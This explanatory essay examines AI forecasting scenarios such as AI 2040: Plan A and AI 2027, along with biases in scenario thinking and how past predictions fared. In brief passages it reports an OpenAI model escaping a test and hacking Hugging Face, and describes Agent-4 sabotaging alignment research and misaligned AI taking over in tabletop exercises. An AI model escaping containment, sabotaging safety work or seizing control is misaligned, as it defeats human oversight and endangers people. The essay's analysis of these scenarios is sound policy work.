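The group concedes that the method has drawbacks. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and readers can't easily tell which details matter or how confident the writers are in each one. Writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped. They may also become too attached to one future, which might not be very likely even if it is their best guess. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client can reasonably refuse to consider a bid without a blueprint, but having one doesn't mean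 the builder should get the contract.

One reader objected that leaders often act out of ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The group lets actors make mistakes, as long as the story explains them. But a writer who mostly has governments follow their interests will probably leave out some of the worst decisions.

The method also fails if planners ignore an unwelcome result. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about a war game that Japanese commanders held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans wrecked the Japanese fleet with a fleet he had waiting to the north. The commanders dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and the real battle went much the same way.

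### AI 2040: Plan A

The group's most ambitious use of the method is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published in July 2026. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has five main options.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months at most, so that it stays ahead of China |
| B | Slows down a little and also holds China back, for example by sabotage |
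| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI gradually and openly, with inspections |
| S | Makes a deal with China to shut AI development down |

The president chooses Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, and Kokotajlo's interviews describe the main steps:

1. In 2029 both countries stop training new models for about six months while they set up inspections. They take joint control of the supply of AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
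2. They trace the chips that already exist. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5 percent, because large data centers are hard to hide and chip companies keep sales records.
3. New research and training take place in data centers that both sides inspect, and companies publish what they do there. Customers' conversations with AI systems stay private.
4. In the early 2030s, companies build better AI up to a limit that both governments raise together.
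5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment inside secure data centers, whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The pause continues until they solve the problem.
6. Around 2040, people hand aligned AI systems the final say over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons, and keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterward.

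In the scenario, life still changes very quickly. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizens' dividend" paid for by this growth.

Alexander explains the case against going much slower. Arms agreements tend to break down, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5 percent of the chips might be able to build superintelligence in a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous system might eventually need so few computers that anyone could hide them.

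Unlike a forecast, *Plan A* assumes that the American government makes good choices. Other countries in the scenario follow their own interests, even if that means trying to cheat. According to Kokotajlo, everything apart from the main recommendations is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. For example, the dividend is a recommendation, but the smaller payments to foreigners are a prediction, and he would eventually like everyone to get the same amount. He admits that the group could have made this distinction clearer.

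### The authors' own odds

Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance that governments follow Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to the summary published with his 80,000 Hours interview. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. The chance that the plan is carried out and avoids catastrophe is then between about 4 percent (0.05 × 0.85) and 17 percent (0.20 × 0.85).

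Lawfare reported in August that the estimated chance of Plan A had risen from 15 to 18 percent and that of Plan D had fallen from 30 to 20 percent. The change followed an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

Kokotajlo thinks the plan's most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, probably in the early years, and the next most likely is that the deal breaks down. The group has tried the plan in about ten tabletop exercises, which went much better on average than its other exercises. But in roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without making research public. Researchers made little progress on alignment, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.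 All the exercises that tested the plan began with both governments interested in a deal.

Kokotajlo now regrets that, in the story, the United States does little to slow its own companies before the 2029 deal with China. He thinks there is about an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, in which case the deal would come too late to prevent it. He would now have the United States regulate its own companies first, which would also show China that it was serious.

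### What happens if the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson supports the plan's basic idea but gives the most detailed criticism of it in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The deal holds back AI software from about 2030, but companies keep building data centers. He calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal then fails and countries start racing, an intelligence explosion could happen much faster than it would have in 2030.

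Davidson cites the plan's estimate that ten times the computing power would make the explosion about five times as fast. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he guessed about three times as fast. The table shows how long an explosion would last if the same explosion would have taken a year in 2030.

| Deal fails in | Five times as fast per tenfold increase | Three times as fast per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
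| 2033 | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The plan already includes an answer to this problem, called "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side could also switch off the other's new chips remotely. If the deal failed, the two countries would destroy the new data centers and go back to roughly the computing power they had before. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centers on each other's soil.

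Davidson doubts that governments would enforce the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects its victim to strike back. Here, fear of retaliation would discourage the cheated country from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, and would probably lose its own in return. By then these would make up most of both economies, and China might have only days to decide whether to attack.

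Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems make the decision. That would make the threat more believable, but governments would have to trust AI with an enormously destructive decision, possibly before anyone had solved alignment.

How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the plan. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can add little risk. But if the risk is 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented a fast explosion, the plan could create the danger it is meant to avoid. Kokotajlo thinks humans would probably lose control in a race, so he has more reason to accept this risk than someone who thinks that is less likely.

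Davidson leans toward the opposite approach, in which governments stop companies from adding chips and let software improve slowly. If this turned out to be a mistake, governments could allow more chips later. Reversing a buildup of chips would be harder, because few owners would agree to destroy valuable data centers. However, software is easier to steal than a data center, and relying on better software instead of larger models could produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer.

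### Disputes about China, politics and growth

Davidson also worries that the plan would help China. Under the plan, the American share of the world's computing power falls from about 80 percent to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent. China would also see every published algorithm. Kokotajlo replies that the United States stays ahead in computing power throughout, and that China is probably already getting American algorithms because the companies' security is weak.

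According to Kokotajlo, the researcher Richard Ngo thinks the scenario reinforces a harmful story about a race with China, even though a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo concedes that Ngo may be right. The group wrote about a race because policymakers in Washington already see the issue that way.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement questioned the politics. By 2028, candidates would have to believe that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy depends on relations with China, and the reader doubted that politicians think this way. The reader also asked why a government facing powerful and unpopular AI companies wouldn't take them over. This question is a good example of asking what happens next. Nationalizing the AI industry would make it harder to keep power spread among many companies.

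Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one. In the scenario, the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. If growth were slower, a race would be no safer, but governments would have less money to support people who lost their jobs, and voters might turn against the deal.

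### Comparing plans across several futures

A plan that works in the scenario it was designed for may do badly in others. Analysts can check for this with *robust decision making*, a method that grew out of the work of Lempert and colleagues. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails, improve the plans and test them again.

Planners can compare the results by *regret*, the gap between a plan's result in one future and the best result any of the plans achieves there. A cautious planner might choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In this invented example, higher scores are better, and regret is in parentheses.

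| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 0 (7) | 7 |
| Strict limits now | 3 (5) | 4 (2) | 7 (0) | 5 |
| Preparation with triggers | 7 (1) | 5 (1) | 5 (2) | 2 |

Under the third plan, the government prepares stricter rules but applies them only if certain warning signs appear. The cautious planner chooses this plan because it is never more than 2 points behind the best one, even though it isn't the best in any of the three futures.

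This choice requires no probabilities, but rough ones can help. The third plan scores 1 point lower than no preparation if progress is slow or continued and 5 points higher if it is rapid, so it does better on average whenever the chance of rapid progress is above one in six. Two officials who put that chance at 25 and 60 percent could agree that some preparation is worthwhile. They might still disagree about strict limits, which can have the highest average score if rapid progress is likely enough.

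The choice also depends on which futures are in the table. Without the rapid future, the no-preparation plan has zero regret and wins easily. Suppose the planner instead keeps all three futures and adds a fourth, in which AI improves so suddenly that the warning signs come too late. No preparation scores 0 there, strict limits score 7, and preparation with triggers scores 1. The largest regret is then 7 for no preparation, 5 for strict limits and 6 for preparation with triggers, so strict limits win. The scores in the original three futures are unchanged, and nobody has said how likely the fourth is.

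Adding a plan that the cautious planner would reject can still change which plan they choose. Suppose someone proposes a drastic plan that scores 0, 0 and 12 in the original three futures. Its largest regret is 8, so the cautious planner wouldn't choose it. But it raises the best possible score under rapid progress to 12, which increases the largest regret of preparation with triggers to 7. Strict limits still have a largest regret of 5, so the planner now chooses them. Planners should therefore check whether their choice still holds after reasonable changes to the lists of plans and futures.

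### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues treat forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios. They distinguish between policies that are useful in many futures and those that make sense only if AGI arrives at a certain time. For example, a government that can evaluate AI systems well will benefit whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety rules make more sense if AGI is coming soon, and they could slow useful research or favor large companies if it isn't.

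The RAND report recommends setting clear, observable triggers for reassessing policies that depend on timing. Its examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. If either happened, planners who had assumed that AGI was far away would need to reconsider.

The software trigger may be close. A two-week project takes one person about 80 working hours. If METR's latest figure of 27 hours kept doubling every four months, it would reach 80 hours in a little over six months, though only at METR's 50 percent success rate. The research trigger is harder to observe because AI companies have the best information and may not want to share it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want companies to develop standard ways to measure it.

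They warn against turning these triggers into "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were expected to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI crosses it. But if a trigger only starts a discussion, governments can easily put off acting. One compromise would be to set a deadline for the discussion and name the official who has to decide.

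The right signal also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for evidence of job losses, but governments need years to pass the laws and build the programs, so they have to start before that evidence arrives.

Some preparations don't depend on settling the dispute about dates. The RAND report doesn't endorse any forecast, but like Kokotajlo, it recommends that governments hire more AI experts and get better at evaluating AI systems now.

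## Why added detail makes a scenario less likely and more convincing

Anyone who plans around a scenario needs a rough idea of how likely it is. Detail makes this hard to judge, because each event a writer adds makes the whole story less likely but often easier to believe.

A *conjunction* is a claim that several things are all true. According to the conjunction rule, it can't be more probable than any one of them:

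P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. Each step seems likely, but the chance that all ten happen is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With 20 such steps, it is about 1 percent. For a ten-step scenario to be as likely as not, each step would have to be about 93 percent likely. As in Carlsmith's chain of premises, the steps don't have to be independent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

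### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

People often break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a woman called Linda, who is 31 and outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. The great majority of participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the description said only that Linda was 31, almost everyone followed the rule. The detail about feminism was persuasive because it fitted the fuller description.

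Adding a motive can also make a scenario more convincing. Students read about John P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above the option that he was a drug addict. When that option also said he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50 percent did. The longer version is less likely, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason.

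Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was more than three times as high for the second question. The table also shows results for a question about oil and for a flood question that was given to students.

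| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody directly contradicted themselves. The forecasters who were asked about the break alone may not have thought of Poland. Someone who gave an invasion a 2 percent chance, and a break a 25 percent chance if it happened, would correctly estimate the chance of both at 0.5 percent. On this reading, the mistake was the estimate of 0.14 percent for the break alone, which was too low, and the added detail reminded people of a real danger.

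Tversky and Kahneman have a less flattering explanation. People find it easier to judge how likely a break would be if the Soviets invaded than how likely both events are. Tversky and Kahneman think this conditional probability, which is higher, raises people's estimate for both events even when they know it doesn't answer the question. The Istanbul results fit both explanations, and both may be partly right.

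The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that errors like these depend on how researchers word the question. According to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, he argued that many of them disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. But asking for percentages isn't enough to prevent them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65 percent gave the second group a higher figure. Counting cases may work better. AGI will arrive only once, but a forecaster can imagine 100 futures that start from today and count how many include an AI takeover, and how many of those begin with a stolen model. This makes it harder to overlook that the second group is part of the first.

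### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can make people think it is more likely, even if they hear no argument for it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. Before the 1976 presidential election, 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it had no effect on their predictions of the team's record.

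Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, but explaining it had no further effect. So a scenario may influence a reader who skips the footnotes about as much as one who studies the reasoning.

In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found similar effects when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Homeowners whom they asked to imagine watching and enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later. A vivid scenario might therefore affect what officials do as well as what they expect.

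People judge an event to be likely if they can easily imagine it happening, which psychologists call the *simulation heuristic*. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this applies to scenario writers, who may overestimate the likelihood of the future they have worked out in detail compared with futures they haven't written. Writers may be more susceptible than their readers because they may spend months imagining a future that takes an hour or two to read about.

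### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Considering many stories is one way to avoid fixating on a single one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts gave probabilities for possible futures of Canada, including its breakup, and of the Japanese economy. Then they worked through detailed scenarios and gave their probabilities again.

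According to the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before they pictured the outcomes in detail, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. Afterward, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's total for Canada was 158 percent. The exercise made them less accurate, because they also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

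Tetlock divided his experts into *hedgehogs*, who explain most things with one big theory, and *foxes*, who combine many ideas and readily change their minds. Foxes are usually better forecasters, but the scenarios misled them more. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the hedgehogs' accuracy scores did not change, while the foxes' scores got worse. Foxes who specialized in the subject did worst.

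LeCompte, in a review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect grew with the amount of detail and was larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. This unevenness makes the error hard to correct. If an expert had inflated every estimate by the same factor, dividing each one by 1.58 would correct them, turning 40 percent into about 25 percent. But if the expert had inflated the estimates for scenarios of change more, those estimates would still be too high after the division.

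Many people who write about AGI are open-minded specialists who imagine great changes in detail. The time AI specialists spend picturing disasters could explain part of the gap between them and superforecasters. Their greater knowledge of AI could also explain part of it, and Tetlock's results don't show how much each contributes. LeCompte notes that the evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy is also limited.

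### The pull of a good story

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom describes another way that stories could mislead people, which he calls *good-story bias*. Much of what people hear about the future comes from films and novels, so futures that make good stories may seem more realistic than they are. Few films are about humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because that would be dull to watch, but it may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots. He recommends giving more weight to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

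It isn't clear whether correcting for this bias should make people more or less worried about AI. They would assign less probability to a long, visible struggle against rebellious machines. They would assign more to a sudden disaster that nobody had time to resist, but also to a future in which hospitals and tax offices take decades to adopt AI and nothing very dramatic happens. Bostrom presents the bias as a supposition and describes the evidence on how people misjudge risks in general as ambiguous.

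Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticized a related habit, *generalizing from fictional evidence*, in which people treat a film such as *The Terminator* as a past case to learn from. A screenwriter chooses events because they suit the film, so the film gives no reason to expect those events to occur together in reality. Daniel Kokotajlo largely agrees, and in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* he calls most fiction dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly.

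He distinguishes *AI 2027* from fiction because his team did try. This is a real difference, but it doesn't make the events in the story evidence. Agent-4 sabotages alignment research because his team thought an AI like that might do so. A skeptic should examine the team's reasons for thinking so, because the scene adds nothing to them.

### The case for detail

Kokotajlo accepts the conjunction rule. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun that each added claim makes a scenario less likely, and that the probability of events happening exactly as in *AI 2027* is "extremely small". He expects broad similarities between the story and what happens, but he doesn't want to defend details such as the winner of the 2028 election.

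Whatever happens will be improbable in its details. A true account of 2020, written in 2018, would have looked implausibly specific. Suppose a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with a 50 percent chance of being right. On average ten will be right, but the chance that all 20 are right is about one in a million. That low probability is not a good reason to dismiss the scenario, because no other account that answers the same 20 questions in equal detail could have a better chance of being entirely right.

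The conjunction rule limits the probability of a whole story, but the story's ending can be more likely because other routes may lead to it. Tversky and Kahneman warn that using scenarios to judge probability favors outcomes that need a series of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. A ten-step plan with a 90 percent chance of success at each step fails about 65 percent of the time, although no single failure is likely. A story in which the plan works therefore makes it look safer than it is, which is a reason to be careful with *Plan A*. Similarly, rejecting the race ending of *AI 2027* as too specific does not show that an AI takeover is unlikely, because there may be many other routes to one.

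Detail also makes it easier to find out that a writer is wrong. For example, "half of all programmers will lose their jobs by 2028" would be easier to refute than "AI will disrupt the job market." Kokotajlo thinks this is one reason few people write scenarios, since nobody can later criticize a prediction that was never written down.

He also finds that adding detail leads him to questions he would not otherwise have asked. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario about AI. To describe a world full of chatbots, he had to consider how they would answer questions about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers and that users would then demand more personality. The exercise would have been useful even if these guesses were wrong, because a general forecast about chatbots would not have raised the question.

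Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, two critics mentioned in Sun's introduction to the interview, argue that *AI 2027* hides how much influence people have over the outcome and makes disaster seem inevitable. Which of the two endings occurs depends on a human decision, but a reader who has read that far may forget how many earlier decisions could have gone differently.

### Separating the core from the details

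If a scenario includes details that its writers don't stand behind, readers need to know which claims matter. They can check by asking what would change if each detail in a passage were false. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which lets it do research 50 times faster. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, and may lose its lead if it stops.

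| Detail | Would OpenBrain face the same dilemma without it? |
|---|---|
| The names OpenBrain and Agent-4 | Yes |
| The date, October 2027 | Yes, although a later date would give people more time to prepare |
| Someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times* | Yes, although fewer people would know about it |
| The rival is Chinese | Mostly, but a single government could order two American companies to stop |
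| Research is 50 times faster | Partly, because the speed determines how much a two-month lead is worth |
| The rival is only two months behind | No, because with a lead of several years OpenBrain could stop and investigate |
| Nobody knows whether Agent-4 is aligned | No |

Falling behind would be much less alarming if research ran at five times the normal speed instead of 50. Two months of research would then equal ten months of ordinary work, rather than about eight years.

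The passage has four core claims: AI speeds up AI research enormously, its developers can't tell whether it is aligned, a rival is close behind, and nobody makes both of them stop. Suppose a reader gives each claim a 60 percent chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance of all four is then about 13 percent. If the reader adds six incidental details, each with a 30 percent chance, the chance of all ten falls to about 1 in 10,000.

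A critic who uses the 1 in 10,000 figure to dismiss the warning is attacking a claim that AI 2027 doesn't make. A reader who accepts the rest of the story because the dilemma is believable makes the opposite mistake. The 13 percent covers only the dilemma, and the race ending also requires that the committee keeps using Agent-4, that Agent-4 is misaligned, and that nobody can stop it later.

Authors should publish their core claims in advance, because afterward it is tempting to call every failed claim a detail. The experts Tetlock studied often defended failed forecasts by saying that they had nearly been right, or had been right about everything except the timing. The date in the table could easily be called a detail because it doesn't affect the logic of the dilemma, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do this year.

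### Whether several scenarios reduce overconfidence

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a first estimate. Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) warns that anchoring is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario. That is a reason to use several, but Abdelwahed and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning counters anchoring and similar biases.

Tetlock's exercises are among the less encouraging results, but he later got a better one in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament he helped lead. Its researchers trained some forecasters to develop scenarios and others to reason about probabilities, for less than an hour a year. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls this a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgments.

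The content of the scenario training helps reconcile the two results. Forecasters learned to look for the forces behind events and to consider best and worst cases, but they were also taught to make their probabilities add up to 100 percent and warned against predicting too much change. The training thus addressed the errors that Tetlock had found in his earlier experts. The lessons about probability may have produced most of the improvement, so it does not show that writing scenarios would help people who had no such instruction.

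Scenarios may also be better for examining the past than for predicting the future. People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. According to LeCompte, Tetlock's experts remembered their own forecasts somewhat more accurately after an exercise about conditions at the time.

### Probabilities, warning signs and rival stories

*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes a disagreement between scenario planners and forecasters. The planners think there are so many possible futures that people can judge only whether each one is plausible, whereas the forecasters believe they can work out the odds. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining the two approaches, so that planners write plausible futures and then judge how likely each one is.

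Probabilities fit badly into a story. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a narrator who has to say, "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". The project instead put extra information in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. A short table of the core claims, with a probability for each, would be easier to find and would let a reader who disagrees with one number see how much the overall probability changes.

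Forecasters can also watch for signs that a scenario is starting to come true. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* discusses the example of a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. Nobody can check a forecast of that war in time for it to be useful, but a forecasting tournament can track earlier events that might lead to it. According to the paper, this helps only if those events really are precursors and point to something people could do.

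Suppose someone gives an AI scenario a 10 percent chance and is watching for a large theft of model weights. If the theft has an 80 percent chance of happening when the scenario is on course and a 40 percent chance otherwise, seeing it should raise the estimate to about 18 percent:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 0.18

If the theft is just as likely either way, it should not change the estimate, even though it appears in the story. Readers can easily forget this when an early scene of a vivid scenario comes true.

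Kokotajlo's remedy is for people to write more scenarios, since any one future looks less certain when readers can see several. His team held a contest to encourage this but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor. The most useful alternatives would come from people who reject a scenario's core claims, because authors who write alternatives to their own scenario usually keep most of its assumptions. Someone who expects organizations to adopt AI slowly could start from the same month as *AI 2027* and show what OpenBrain's customers, insurers and regulators do next.

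Given Tetlock's results, though, anyone who collects rival stories should also check that their probabilities add up to 100 percent. Suppose a group gives 40 percent to a race, 35 percent to slow adoption, 30 percent to a treaty and 25 percent to "something else". The total is 130 percent, so the group has to cut 30 points. "Something else" covers every future that nobody in the group has imagined, and it may deserve more than 25 percent, but the group will be tempted to cut it because it has no characters or plot to make it seem real.

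## How AI scenarios have compared with events

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers 2022 to 2026, so readers can now compare nearly all of it with what happened. They can check only the early parts of *AI 2027*, because its most dramatic events are still in the future.

### How "What 2026 Looks Like" did

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the editor Clara Collier (2026) goes through Kokotajlo's old predictions with him and calls them "frighteningly accurate". He had written that excitement about AI would build through 2023, that training the largest models would cost over $100 million, and that revenue would soon cover the cost. He also predicted the fight between the United States and China over chip restrictions, though he expected it in 2024 and it began in 2022.

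He predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about model size and more about letting models run longer before answering. Models would write "notes to self" and work in "bureaucracies", in which one model calls on another and a third reviews the result. This fairly describes today's reasoning models and teams of agents. He worked forward one step at a time, as his team later did for *AI 2027*. He says he was lucky to get the exact years right.

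His biggest miss was expecting AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split the internet by 2026 into ideological camps, each with its own technology. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it did not. He thought agents would come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained them on math, coding and web research problems instead. He underestimated how many people would regularly use chatbots, predicting hundreds of millions by 2026, and there are now more than a billion.

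*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is an outside attempt to score the essay. The grader, identified there only as Jonny, picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Fully right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Just over half of the predictions were fully right, but the share fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. One correct estimate was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. One incorrect prediction was that the hype would fade in 2024 as chatbots stopped gaining users quickly. Technical claims seemed to be more accurate than claims about society, which is a reason to be more careful with *AI 2027*'s predictions about governments and workers than with its predictions about computing power.

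The scores are rough. Jonny spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after comments from Eli Lifland, who coauthored *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. A score of 19 out of 35 is also hard to judge, because nobody has scored a rival scenario from 2021 on the same questions. People still discuss this essay partly because it did well, and they have probably forgotten others that did badly.

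### The 65 percent figure

In February 2026 two of the authors of *AI 2027* graded its predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated a "pace of progress" for each number in the scenario. A pace of 100 percent means that reality is keeping up. In the simplest case,

pace = (time the scenario takes to reach a level) / (time reality takes to reach it)

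If the scenario reaches some level six months after publication and real events take eight, their pace is 75 percent of the scenario's. The overall figure in February was about 65 percent, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

The pace also gives a crude way to correct the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would happen between about August 2027 and late 2028. In February the team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its own adjusted range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

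The individual results vary a lot.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench miss is larger than it looks because the best models started at 72 percent and gained only 2.5 of the 13 points that the team expected. Respondents in a separate survey were also too optimistic. They expected a best score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, but the actual best was 81 percent.

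The average of such different results depends on how they are weighted. Suppose one category contains three predictions, all at 100 percent of the pace, and another contains one at 20 percent. Averaging the categories gives 60 percent, while averaging the predictions gives 80 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging individual predictions would have given 75 percent. They chose the less flattering method because they thought it was the better indicator, but a reader who sees only "65 percent" could easily think the figure is more exact than it is.

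Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were also accurate. AI agents appeared as personal assistants but were not widely used, while coding agents became useful much faster. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government has brought its AI companies together in a national project by then, but the team saw no sign of this in August. The team also overestimated how important the public would consider AI, which it called its biggest predictive error.

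### Disputes over the grading

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from October, was more favorable. It concluded that events were only about a month behind the scenario, partly because it credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82 percent on SWE-bench Verified in late September. Commenters pointed out that this score came from letting the model make several attempts in parallel and choosing among them, and that the check compared a prediction about one computer-use test with scores on a revised version of that test. One commenter calculated that progress on SWE-bench was at least a third slower than the scenario predicted, even counting parallel attempts.

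Critics of the team's own grading have focused on *uplift*, or how much AI speeds up people's work. Uplift drives the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*, so it arguably matters more than revenue or company valuations. It was also among the worst results, at only 17 percent of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that the 17 percent figure is low mostly because they lowered their estimate of where uplift started. Suppose the scenario had AI multiply research speed by 1.2 at first and 1.4 a year later, but the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. Both increases are 0.2, but a grader who measures from the scenario's starting point of 1.2 would count a rise of only 0.05, a quarter of what was predicted. So the 17 percent means that the team had overestimated how useful AI already was in early 2025, not that uplift grew at a sixth of the expected speed. The overestimate was still a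 real error, and people could have investigated the number at the time.

### A flaw in the timelines model

The supplement that estimated when AI would take over coding also drew criticism. In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of it. One complaint was about the version of the model in which each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before.

In the earlier example, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. At that rate, an AI that can do one-hour tasks now will be able to do 2,000-hour tasks, about a year's work, in 27 months. An AI that can do only one-second tasks now will reach the same level in 36 months. Its tasks are 3,600 times shorter at the start, but it takes only nine months longer, because the doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 40 months. If every doubling took four months,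 the difference would be almost four years.

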